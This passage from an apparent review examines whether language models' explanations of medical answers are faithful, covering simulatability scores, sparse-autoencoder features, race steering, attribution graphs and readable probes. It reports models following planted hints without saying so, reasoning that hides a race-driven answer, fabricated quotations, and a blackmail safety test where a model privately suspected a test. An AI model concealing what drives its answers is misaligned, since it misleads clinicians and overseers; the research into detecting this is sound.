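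Exam questions may also be easy because the models were trained on them or on very similar questions. In 2025, Suhana Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". Afolabi and colleagues report that accuracy dropped substantially for every model. A model that had worked out the diagnosis should have chosen the new option, so the drop suggests that models often pick a familiar answer instead. However, the new version is also harder in itself, because it requires rejecting every other option rather than just choosing the best one.

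In a related check, Xu and colleagues shuffled the answer options for GPT-4o-mini, and its accuracy fell from 77% to 39%. Such a large drop is hard to reconcile with Afolabi and colleagues' finding that answer position had little effect on their three models. The drop may be specific to this smaller, older model or to how the researchers scored the shuffled answers, so the result needs replication before anyone builds on it.

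The reply about easy questions is right about what the tests can show, but it doesn't justify treating the chain of thought as an explanation. Doctors will also use these models for easy questions, and they will read the reasoning that comes with the answers. If that reasoning doesn't influence the answer, the fact that it comes first is no reason to trust it more than an explanation written afterwards. Either may still be faithful, but only a test can show that. Instructions don't seem to help much. When Xu and colleagues told two of the models that the final answer must follow from the written steps, the results hardly changed.

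It is still unclear whether the stated reasoning drives the answer on hard questions, because none of these studies selected questions that a model answers correctly only with a chain of thought. Drug doses for children would be a good first test. Ji and colleagues' benchmark already contains medical calculations, on which the seven models scored between 74% and 89%. A tester could let a model work out a dose for a child who weighs 12 kg, change the weight to 21 kg halfway through the chain, and see which weight the final dose fits.

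## Whether a model's explanation predicts its answer for the next patient

Doctors who read a model's explanations every day come to expect certain answers from it. These expectations can be accurate even if the explanations played no part in producing the answers. A model can therefore fail tests that edit its chain of thought and still give readers information about how it decides. Researchers can measure this information by having someone read an explanation and predict the model's answer for the next patient.

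### Scoring an explanation by the predictions it allows

Mayne and colleagues built such a test, with language models in the role of the doctor:

1. A model reads a patient description, answers yes or no, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar patient from the same dataset.
3. A second model, the predictor, reads both descriptions and the first answer, and predicts the first model's answer for the second patient. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
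4. The first model answers for the second patient, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The test measures simulatability, or how well an observer who has read an explanation can predict the model's answers to related cases. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls this version counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, the observer predicts the model's answer to the case the explanation is about.

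The score is called normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the researchers pair the man between 60 and 70 whom the model diagnosed with heart disease with 100 similar patients, including the man between 40 and 50. The predictor correctly predicts 70 of the model's 100 answers without the explanation and 79 with it. The NSG is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30, so the explanation reduced the predictor's mistakes by 30%. A score of 1 means perfect prediction with the explanation, 0 means no change in accuracy, and a negative score means the explanation lowered accuracy. The formula divides by the error rate without the explanation because a predictor that is already right 90% of the time can improve by at most ten percentage points.

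The similar patients are real records that differ from the first in at most two features. Earlier tests often used artificial edits, which can produce impossible patients. When Mayne and colleagues tried one such method on breast cancer records, it produced a record of a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. Using real records avoids this problem and allows two features to change together, as they often do in real patients.

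### Results for heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Three datasets were medical, covering heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer recurrence. The other four covered incomes, employees leaving their jobs, a bank's marketing campaign, and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. Five models served as predictors.

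Every model's explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%). With GPT-5.2's explanations, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%. In the Qwen 3 family, NSG increased steadily with size, from 11% for the smallest model to 36% for the largest, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. The Qwen models' final explanations helped predictors more than their chains of thought did, although the chains were more than five times as long.

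Average NSG was highest on the diabetes dataset, at 42.8%, and lowest on the self-driving dilemmas, at 6.0%. NSG may be lower on the other two medical datasets, heart disease and breast cancer, than on diabetes. For Qwen3-32B, it was 27% on those two and the income dataset combined, compared with 36% on all seven datasets. For the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, NSG on breast cancer was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

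The models' medical answers were often wrong. The best accuracy was 61.0% on heart disease, 67.4% on diabetes and 75.3% on breast cancer. The breast cancer result came from the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, which gave nearly everyone in a dataset the same answer. The prompt stated that 70% of the patients in the original study had no recurrence, so a model could do well by always predicting none. A high NSG therefore shows that explanations reveal something about how a model decides, but it doesn't measure whether the decisions are correct. Explanations improved predictions of the model's answers by 11.9 points when the model reported high confidence and by 4.5 points when it reported low confidence, yet only 57% of the high-confidence answers were correct, compared with 68% of the low-confidence ones. Models rarely reported low confidence, so this comparison is rough.

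### Self-knowledge, or any sensible explanation

To test whether any competent explanation would have helped the predictors, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one that a model from a different family had written for the same answer. NSG fell in all five families, by 1.7 points (Gemma 3) to 4.3 points (GPT-5). In a wider comparison that included the weaker models, the advantage of a model's own explanations was largest on breast cancer, followed closely by heart disease.

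In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon quit. GPT-5.2's explanation mainly cited how recently she had joined, while Sonnet's mainly cited her low salary for someone with her education. A second employee had been at the company longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 changed its answer for this employee, and Sonnet didn't. All five predictors correctly predicted both models' second answers when they read each model's own explanation, but got both wrong when they read the other model's.

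Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is consistent but small. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with other models', so other models' explanations provided almost nine tenths of the benefit. Since the predictors were initially wrong in about 28% of cases, the difference amounts to roughly one extra correct prediction in 100.

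Much of the remaining benefit may come from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect too many changes. When the first model's answer stayed the same, predictors wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one. Any sensible explanation might have this effect, because it reminds the predictor that several findings support the answer and that one small difference may not change it.

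"Self-knowledge" may also be too strong a term. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a language model has no access to the process that generates its outputs, so its explanations are unlikely to come from introspection. But the advantage doesn't require introspection, because the same weights produce both the answer and the explanation. A model that relies heavily on length of service in its answer may also emphasize it in its explanation.

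*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used a different test and found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on identical data to predict how changes to a prompt would affect Qwen's behaviour. Llama predicted Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself, and the result was the same when Llama was the target. The researchers allow that an advantage might appear with more training data. Whether the model uses introspection matters less to a doctor than whether she learns something from its explanation that she couldn't have guessed. On the evidence from Mayne and colleagues, she usually learns only a little more from it than she would from another model's explanation.

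### How an explanation can omit the decisive factor and still score well

These results are compatible with the perturbation tests, in which medical models followed planted hints but rarely mentioned them. The invented example shows why. Suppose 60 of the 100 similar patients differ from the older man in their chest pain or ECG, and the other 40 differ in age. The model's explanation mentions only the chest pain and the ECG.

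| Difference from the older man | Patients | Predicted correctly without the explanation | Predicted correctly with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain or ECG | 60 | 42 | 57 |
| Age | 40 | 28 | 22 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 79 |

The NSG is still 0.30, although the explanation made predictions worse for every group of patients in which age differed. A perturbation test that changed the man's age would correctly classify the same explanation as unfaithful, because that test checks whether the explanation discloses one particular cause. NSG measures how much the explanation improves an observer's predictions on average over ordinary differences between patients, and ordinary records seldom contain anything like a line that suggests a wrong answer. A good NSG also doesn't show that the stated reasoning produced the answer, since an explanation written afterwards can score just as well.

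Omissions of this kind do occur in the data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white female manager who had never married earned more than $50,000 a year, and explained this mainly by her occupation. For a black, divorced woman with an otherwise identical profile, it predicted the opposite. The explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. (Both changed at once, so it isn't clear which one mattered.)

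Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors mispredicted the model's answer to the next case after reading it. The rate of such explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen3-0.6B among the ten models for which they list one, with GPT-5.2 at 7.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 6.4%. These rates probably overstate the harm somewhat, because they can include cases the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation. Some models also answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and no explanation could help anyone predict that variation.

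Other cases are hard to excuse. In one of the self-driving dilemmas, GPT-5.2 let the car continue straight and kill four men when it could have swerved and killed four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the four men.

### From tidy tables to clinical notes

The three medical datasets describe each patient by 8 to 13 features, and the researchers sorted the numbers into ranges such as "prediabetic glucose". An explanation that names one of these features is easy to apply to the next patient, whose description uses the same terms. In clinical notes, by contrast, two doctors may describe the same symptom quite differently. When Mayne and colleagues applied their method to short written scenarios about social stereotypes, NSG was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about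 35% for each in the main test. The subject matter may partly explain the drop, since NSG was also low on the moral dilemmas.

Yes-or-no answers lose information too. If a change in blood pressure lowers the model's probability of heart disease from 95% to 55%, the answer stays the same and the test records no effect, while a drop from 51% to 49% counts as a reversal. An explanation may also name the right factors without showing how much of each would change the answer. For example, one explanation for the younger man lists his normal blood pressure and cholesterol as reassuring. The next patient has high blood pressure and borderline high cholesterol, and a reader has to guess whether that is enough to change the answer from no to yes.

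The score also depends on who makes the predictions. The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 points from explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found the same pattern with general-knowledge questions. Explanations improved a weaker model's predictions by about 31 points and a stronger model's by about 15, and the kinds of follow-up question with the largest gains varied with the predicting model. When 28 volunteers made the predictions, accuracy rose by only two points. Clinicians may differ from both the models and the volunteers, and a developer could inflate the score by choosing a weak predictor and favorable follow-up questions.

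Karvonen and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against generalising from the tables. They searched responses to real users' prompts for behaviour that seemed odd, then had an AI agent look for the cause by editing the prompt and sampling new responses. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from a Gemma model misdescribed the range of numbers a small program could return. When the agent renamed two of the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses made the mistake.

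They then had five models predict the effects of such edits on two Qwen models. The predictors did no better with the Qwen models' own explanations than with the conversation alone. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this result differs from the earlier one because classifying patients from a table is unlike making an odd mistake in open-ended text.

Selecting for surprising behaviour probably matters as much. If a model reacts to blood pressure the way any doctor would, a conventional explanation predicts its answers well, whether or not it describes what the model did. The same explanation is useless for predicting its answers when the model reacts to the name of a variable. Doctors most need an explanation when an answer surprises them, so the negative result may be closer to their situation, although it doesn't come from clinical questions.

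### What misleading rate a treatment decision could tolerate

A misleading explanation harms a patient only if the doctor relies on her expectation instead of running the model on the new patient, the expectation affects the treatment, and nobody else notices the mistake. If one in ten misleading cases met all three conditions, a rate of 7% would mean that 7 patients in 1,000 got the wrong treatment. That might be acceptable when the choice is whether to repeat a blood test, but it would be far too many for chemotherapy.

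An evaluation also has to count the mistakes that explanations prevent. In the table above, the explanation led to 15 more correct predictions in one group and 6 fewer in the other. The explanation is worth having if a new mistake does less than two and a half times as much harm as a prevented one would have done. A new mistake could easily do more harm than that, because a doctor who has just read a convincing reason has less cause to double-check.

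An overall rate can also be wrong for the decision at hand. In the breast cancer data, explanations were 1.83 times as likely to be highly misleading when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. If the rate were 7% for other pairs, it would be about 13% for these. Differences in the degree of malignancy didn't raise the rate, even though that feature influenced the models' answers more than any other. A doctor considering radiotherapy would therefore need the rate for that feature rather than the average. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not be enough where safety requires a guarantee about the worst case.

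For most treatment decisions, doctors have little reason to tolerate any rate of wrong predictions from an explanation, because they can enter the second patient's details and see what the model answers. Karvonen and colleagues point out that, for all tests of this kind, anyone who can query the model can run the comparison directly. An explanation can still suggest which details to vary, but one that leaves out age won't prompt anyone to vary it. Hospitals and developers should therefore routinely test age, sex and earlier treatment, whether or not the model mentions them.

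### Attempts to make explanations more faithful

Changing the prompt has helped little so far. Mayne and colleagues prompted Qwen3-32B to act as a diagnosis assistant, a physician or a cardiologist, and made similar variations for breast cancer and income. NSG stayed between 26% and 30%. McMillan and colleagues put ten worked examples before each medical exam question. On their scale from −1 to 1, this raised the faithfulness of GPT-4.1-mini from 0.17 to 0.21 but lowered that of the larger Llama model from 0.22 to 0.15. They also hid key details of the question behind placeholders until the model asked for them, which didn't clearly help either. None of these differences is distinguishable from chance.

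The same study found larger differences between models with and without instruction tuning, later training that teaches a model to follow requests. Faithfulness was 0.22 with tuning and 0.08 without it for the larger Llama model, and 0.29 with tuning and 0.02 without it for the smaller one. The confidence intervals overlap here too, and McMillan and colleagues caution that the tuned models may simply have followed the test's instructions more consistently. But Mayne and colleagues saw a similar trend in Olmo 3, a model family with published versions from each stage of training. NSG stayed flat or fell during the early stages, then mostly rose, reaching 34% in the final version of the largest reasoning model.

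Some medical projects train models for "faithfulness", by which they mean basing answers on medical evidence. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) rewarded models for asking a clear clinical question, searching for evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and reviewing the conclusion. Across seven medical benchmarks, the accuracy of a small Qwen model rose from 52.5% to 61.2%. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) requires retrieved evidence to support every claim in an explanation. Such training is valuable because it can produce justifications that a doctor can check, but it doesn't reward a model for disclosing what led to its answer.

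Researchers have trained models to disclose the causes of their answers mainly outside medicine. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted words into everyday reasoning questions and checked whether the answer changed. If "Jordan stayed late" becomes "Jordan secretly stayed late", a model may no longer answer that Jordan wanted to be helpful. They rewarded two small models for mentioning the inserted word when it had changed the answer, and for leaving it out when it hadn't. The correlation between a word's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and it was about as high on new kinds of question. The training carried over only weakly, if at all, to disclosing the influence of a user's stated opinion.

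They also trained models only to predict whether an inserted word had changed their answer. These models learned this about equally well, but still struggled to mention the word when asked to explain their answers. So a model can have the information a doctor needs and leave it out of its explanation. A direct question such as "Would your answer change if he were 45?" may draw out more of that information from a trained model than "Why?".

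Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded chains of thought that helped another model predict the answer to a related question. The training improved the detection of planted cues by 35 points, but predictions on more varied questions by only 2. It also did not carry over from cues favoring an answer to cues against one. After such training, a model's explanation might mention a referral letter that suggested angina but not one that dismissed it.

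Training on a wider range of behaviour hasn't solved the problem. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on tens of thousands of explanations from their own investigations. The new explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations' confident, specific claims were often wrong. If clinicians resemble the strong predictors, they would predict a model's answers more accurately without these explanations.

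## Finding the basis of a prediction inside the model

A tester who suspects that a model relies on a patient's age can change the age in the prompt and see whether the prediction changes. This doesn't work when the model infers something that the prompt never states. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, studied hospital discharge summaries of Black and white patients, only 4.3% of which mentioned race. A model might still infer race from the diagnoses or the social history, and this could affect its prediction, but the tester would have no mention of race to change. A researcher with the model's weights can instead look for a representation of race in the activations.

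### Splitting activations into features

A layer computes several thousand numbers for each token, and few of them have a clear meaning by themselves. The same number may be high in passages about kidney failure, contract law and football. A common explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have numbers for, so each concept is a pattern across many numbers, and the patterns overlap.

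To take these patterns apart, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder. Its input is the activation for one token, and its output is a short list of active *features*, each with a strength. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, write the reconstruction of an activation x as

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Each d is a fixed pattern of numbers, as long as x itself. Each f is the strength of that feature for this token, and b is a constant. There are many more features than numbers in x, but nearly all the strengths are zero. Training adjusts the network to minimise

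loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

Here ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, S(f) is a penalty that grows as more features become active, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, the network could reconstruct each activation perfectly by spreading it over thousands of features, which would be no easier to interpret than the original activation. The penalty limits it to perhaps 20 active features per token.

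The autoencoder's features come without labels, so researchers, or more often another language model, read the passages in which a feature is most active and describe what those passages have in common.

Researchers can check the result by replacing x with x̂ in the language model. If the model then predicts text less well, the features leave out information it uses. As an example of how much can be left out, O'Neill and colleagues cite Claude 3 Sonnet, which could list all the London boroughs, although an autoencoder with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. To reduce such gaps, the team trained autoencoders on a single field, using about 195,000 medical questions. These explained up to 20% more of the variation in the activations than general-purpose autoencoders did.

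### A race feature that also responds to jail

Ahsan and Wallace used existing autoencoders for two small open models from Google, the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They recorded how strongly each feature activated on each discharge summary, then trained a simple classifier to use these activations to distinguish Black patients from white patients. In both models, the most informative feature was one that activated on references to African American ethnicity. That feature alone separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one, where 0.5 is chance.

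The feature was active on "African American" and on conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It was also active on incarceration, gunshot wounds, altercations with the police and cocaine use.

This shows an association in the model's activations, but not that it affects any answer. To test that, researchers have to change the activations. One method, patching, copies activations from one run of the model into another. Suppose a model reads a short case about Ms Johnson, who has multiple sclerosis, and answers yes when asked whether she is at risk of depression. Researchers run the same case with a Mr Smith, save the activations from one layer, and insert them while the model processes Ms Johnson's case. If the answer changes to no, those activations carry information about the patient's sex and the model uses it. Repeating this for each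 layer shows which layers hold the information. Researchers who did this with clinical text found that information about sex was concentrated in the middle layers, and that changing it there altered the predicted risk of depression. Information about race was more spread out and harder to change cleanly.

Ahsan and Wallace used another method, steering, which raises or lowers one feature without changing the others. They gave the models 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The models had to state the patient's race, answer yes or no, and give their reasoning. When Ahsan and Wallace raised the race feature, the share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and by 80 in the larger one. Raising a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively.

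Ahsan and Wallace print one of these cases. Before steering, the model wrote that the note did not mention race and that nothing suggested a risk of belligerence. After steering, it gave the patient's race as African American and answered yes, on the grounds that the patient was under stress, anxious and taking medication for a mental health condition. They searched the reasoning in all the steered outputs for words such as "Black", "African" and "racial" and found none. A nurse who read the reasoning would think the warning was based on the patient's mental health.

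Ahsan and Wallace describe this as manipulating "only patient race", which slightly overstates it. The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and fights with the police, so raising it may have added those associations too, and a model that represents a patient as recently arrested might predict belligerence for that reason. It is disturbing in itself that a single feature combines the two. The size of the effect also depends partly on the method, because they chose a steering strength that gave a high share of "yes" answers without garbled text on 100 other summaries. The 51 and 80 points therefore measure the effect of strong steering, not how much race matters for an ordinary patient.

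The finding about the written reasoning is better supported. The same change made the model write "African American" on one line and switch its answer on the next, but the model did not link the two in the reasons it then gave.

### Why removing the feature helped so little

If raising a feature creates a bias, setting it to zero might remove one. Ahsan and Wallace first tried this on an easy task, in which the models invented patients with a given condition. They compared it with adding a sentence to the prompt that warned against stereotypes. The share of invented patients who were Black fell in each case:

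| Condition | Unchanged model | Warning in the prompt | Feature set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

They then moved to tasks closer to hospital work. They wrote "African-American" or "white" into otherwise identical copies of real notes and asked whether the patient was at risk of one of these three conditions. In a separate set of 100 cases, they asked whether to give a patient pain medication.

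Race shifted the models' answers in all five combinations of model and task. The largest shift was for fibroids, where the odds of "yes" were about 1.7 times as high for a Black patient, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 62%. In the other four, the odds differed by a factor of about 1.2. For pain medication, the smaller model slightly favoured Black patients and the larger one white patients.

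This time, removing race features barely helped. When Ahsan and Wallace set seven race-related features to zero in the smaller model and nine in the larger one, three of the five gaps did not change, and the gap for fibroids shrank by about a tenth. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race worked better, reducing four of the five gaps, although it over-corrected for cocaine abuse.

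Setting the race features to zero did not close the gaps, so most of the effect must have come from something other than these features. Ahsan and Wallace suspect that in long clinical notes, information about race is spread out and entangled with medical concepts. For example, a feature for high blood pressure in pregnancy may carry some information about race, but removing it would also remove information the model needs for the diagnosis. Some of the effect may also come from the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

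A hospital could still use the method to find possible problems. The features revealed an association that the written reasoning did not, and the hospital could then test for it by editing notes. But an auditor who removed the race features and concluded that the model was fair would have been wrong.

### Looking for the influence of a wrong hint

Medical models often follow misleading hints without mentioning them. In *Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering*, Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026) tested MedGemma-27B on 1,273 exam questions with and without a line stating that most of the model's colleagues believed a wrong answer. On 135 questions, the model answered correctly without the line but gave the suggested wrong answer with it.

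The researchers compared the activations in the two versions of each of these questions and found features that differed sharply in layers 27 and 28. Suppressing these features, even strongly, corrected none of the answers, although they had looked like the mechanism by which the hint worked. The set of features that differed most also changed quickly from layer to layer, with an overlap of only 33% between layers 26 and 27, but the overall direction of the difference in activations stayed much the same.

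A list of the features that respond to a hint therefore does not by itself explain the answer. The failure may have occurred because the features were by-products, or because they were real causes that other features could replace. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz favour the second explanation. The same difficulty arises when a tester deletes one of several findings that all support a diagnosis.

A less targeted intervention did better. Subtracting the average difference between the hinted and unhinted activations from the whole of layer 29 corrected 21.9% of the wrong answers, while the model kept 91.2% of its correct answers to questions without a hint. Sorting the questions into two groups, each with its own correction, raised the first figure to 29.2% but lowered the second to 73.0%. The averages came from all 135 cases, apparently the same ones the method was then used to correct, so it may do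 worse on new questions.

Neither version would be much use in a clinic. Nobody knows in advance which questions contain a misleading hint, so the correction would have to stay on all the time. On 1,000 questions with such a hint, about 106 answers would go wrong, and the milder version would correct about 23 of them. On 1,000 questions without a hint, the model would get 800 right without the correction, and the milder version would make about 70 of those wrong. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz regard this loss of knowledge as a critical barrier to clinical use. They did not compare their method with telling the model to ignore the colleagues.

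### Tracing one diagnosis through the model

Steering shows that a feature can change an answer, but not how. In the belligerence experiment, the race feature may have led to "yes" directly or through features for drugs or violence. An attribution graph is a way to tell these routes apart. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their own company, Anthropic.

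A graph takes one prompt and one word of the model's output, and shows which features led from the prompt to the word. The researchers make it as follows:

1. They train a more readable substitute for those parts of the model that process each token separately. It has 30 million features across all layers.
2. They run the prompt through the substitute. They copy the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, from the original model. "Error nodes" stand for everything the features fail to reproduce.
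3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output word.
4. They drop the weak connections and group features with related meanings by hand.
5. They suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

In the main medical example, a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. When asked which one further symptom to check for, Claude answered "visual disturbances". This is a good symptom to check for because the findings suggest preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect vision.

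The connections from the prompt to the model's answer, "visual disturbances", ran through a group of features for preeclampsia, a word that doesn't appear in the prompt. If the model had produced this answer without representing the disease, simply because the words often occur together, the connections should have run straight from the words in the prompt to the answer, according to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026). Pregnancy contributed most to the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease were active at the same time.

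Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the preeclampsia features. Claude's most likely answer changed to "decreased appetite", a common symptom of the gallbladder diseases that it had also represented. This is strong evidence that Claude used preeclampsia as an intermediate step in reaching its original answer. In this case, it also supports Claude's explanation of that answer, which said that the findings strongly suggested preeclampsia and that visual disturbances were a warning sign.

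Another of their cases was less clear. A 45-year-old man is tired and short of breath, and his ankles swell by the evening. Claude proposed asking about chest pain, explaining that it would raise the likelihood of a more acute heart problem and change the urgency of the case. The graph contained features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, and these favoured the word "chest", but they received only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model had compared the two diagnoses or whether the danger of a heart attack had influenced its choice. The graph therefore neither confirms nor refutes Claude's explanation, though a cardiologist would probably find it sensible.

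The researchers chose these examples because the method worked on them. They report that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it explained only a small fraction of what the model computed. Large error nodes and interventions with the wrong effect are both signs that a graph leaves out too much. Because the graph takes the attention patterns as given, it also can't explain why the model drew on the blood pressure reading at one point and the headache at another. The method takes hours of expert work and yields an account only about one time in four, so doctors can't yet use it to get explanations on request for individual patients.

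### Turning activations into text and back

Interpreting graphs and feature lists takes training. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method whose output is ordinary prose. It uses three copies of one language model. The *target* is the model under study and stays unchanged. The *verbaliser* writes a description of an activation from the target. The *reconstructor* produces an estimate of the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser and the reconstructor when the estimate is close to the original. The principle is the same as in a sparse autoencoder, with a paragraph of text in place of the list of features.

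Anthropic has used the method mainly in safety testing. In a simulated blackmail scenario, the descriptions contained sentences such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although Claude's output did not mention a test. Anthropic also had auditors try to discover a motive that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, auditors who had the descriptions succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for auditors with other interpretability tools.

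In a hospital, one could apply the method to a discharge summary and check whether the descriptions mention race, but a mention would be hard to interpret because the descriptions are sometimes false. One description stated that the original text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which it did not. Anyone can catch such an error by rereading the text. But the method is meant to reveal hidden information, and errors about that are the hardest to detect. If a description states that the patient is Black and the summary does not mention race, rereading the summary won't show whether the model inferred race or the verbaliser invented it.

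A description can reproduce most of the activation and still contain a false sentence, if that sentence has little effect on the reconstruction. One could test the sentence about race by deleting it to see whether the reconstruction gets worse, then changing the corresponding activations to see whether the prediction changes. Anthropic pays more attention to recurring themes than to single claims, and tries to confirm findings by independent methods before trusting them.

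The method also takes a lot of compute, since it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation. At 300 tokens each, describing one layer's activations for a 500-token patient note would take 150,000 tokens.

### A predictor that shows its own arithmetic

Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, uses features differently, as the inputs of a small predictor that people can read. The task is to predict from a clinical trial's registered plan, or protocol, whether the trial will finish or stop early. Shen passes the protocol through an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and an autoencoder with 65,536 features. For each feature with a reliable name, the predictor records only whether it is active anywhere in the protocol (z = 1) or not (z = 0). It then computes

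log-odds of the outcome = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Shen fitted the weights on 6,000 past trials, and 162 features received nonzero weights. Such a predictor is called a probe. Its formula shows how each feature affects the prediction. For example, a feature with a weight of 0.4 multiplies the odds by about 1.5 when it is present. For each of the five largest contributions, the probe also shows the passage where the feature was most active. The probe is readable like the pneumonia model, but its inputs come from an opaque network.

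The probe reached a balanced accuracy of 64.8% on 1,000 trials, where 50% is chance. When Shen asked two language models directly for a prediction, deepseek-v4-flash reached 61.2% and GPT-5.6-luna 64.5%. A version of the probe that used the exact strengths of the features reached 69.3% but lost the explanations. None of these methods is accurate enough to use for deciding whether to fund a trial.

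Shen then compared the probe's explanations with those of deepseek-v4-flash and GPT-5.6-terra on 250 protocols. Each language model had to make a prediction and support it with up to five word-for-word quotations. The comparison uses two standard measures. If f(x) is the prediction for protocol x,

comprehensiveness = average of |f(x) − f(x without the cited passages)|

sufficiency = average of |f(x) − f(the cited passages alone)|

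Suppose a method gives a trial a 70% chance of finishing. The figure falls to 44% when the cited passages are removed from the protocol, and to 65% when only those passages are kept. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.26, and sufficiency is the second, 0.05. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because the prediction depends on the passages, and low sufficiency, because the passages are nearly enough by themselves. Deleting any text can change a prediction, so Shen divides the effect of deleting the cited passages by the effect of deleting random passages of the same length. If the random deletion lowers the figure from 70% to 60%, the ratio is 2.6.

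That was the probe's average ratio for trial completion. The ratio was 1.4 for deepseek-v4-flash and 1.2 for GPT-5.6-terra, so the passages they cited mattered only slightly more than random ones. For 37% of the protocols, deepseek-v4-flash returned exactly the same probability after Shen deleted all the evidence it had cited. The probe had no such advantage in estimating how many participants a trial would enrol, where all three ratios were between 1.8 and 1.9.

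The gap on trial completion may partly reflect how the methods express a probability. The probe calculates a number that reflects even very small changes, while a language model writes its probability as text and probably tends to round it, so a small shift can be lost. Protocols may also repeat information, in which case deleting one mention is weak evidence of whether the prediction depends on that information, as with the redacted exam questions.

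That excuse does not apply to the result on quotations. Shen could not find 16% to 19% of the language models' quotations in the protocol, even after allowing for small differences in wording. The probe's passages were all exact because it copies them from the text. Anyone who uses a language model to review documents could already have a program search for each quotation and flag any it can't find.

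The probe's arithmetic is exact, but the passages it displays are a less certain guide to the basis of its prediction. A feature counts as present if it is active anywhere in the text, so deleting the passage where it is most active may not remove it if it is also active in another. In 21% of the protocols, deleting the passages the probe displayed did not move its prediction of trial completion in the expected direction.

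### What the probe explains

The probe's explanations apply only to the probe's own predictions. Shen doesn't ask Llama to predict anything in this comparison, and the probe's weights come from past trials, not from Llama. The explanations show that Llama's activations contain information associated with trials stopping early. They don't show that Llama would use this information if asked for a prediction, or how deepseek-v4-flash and GPT-5.6-terra make their predictions.

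Information that a researcher can read from a model's activations may have little effect on its answers. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) looked for 17 broad groups of diagnoses, such as diseases of the circulation, in 11 open models. Their labels were the codes that hospital staff had assigned to discharge summaries. A single feature could often identify the right group, about equally well in early and late layers. They then added the pattern for the correct group to the activations and measured how much the model's answers shifted. In one model, the effect was more than ten times as large in some layers as in others where the group was just as easy to read. A probe could therefore find a diagnosis in a layer where it hardly influences the answer.

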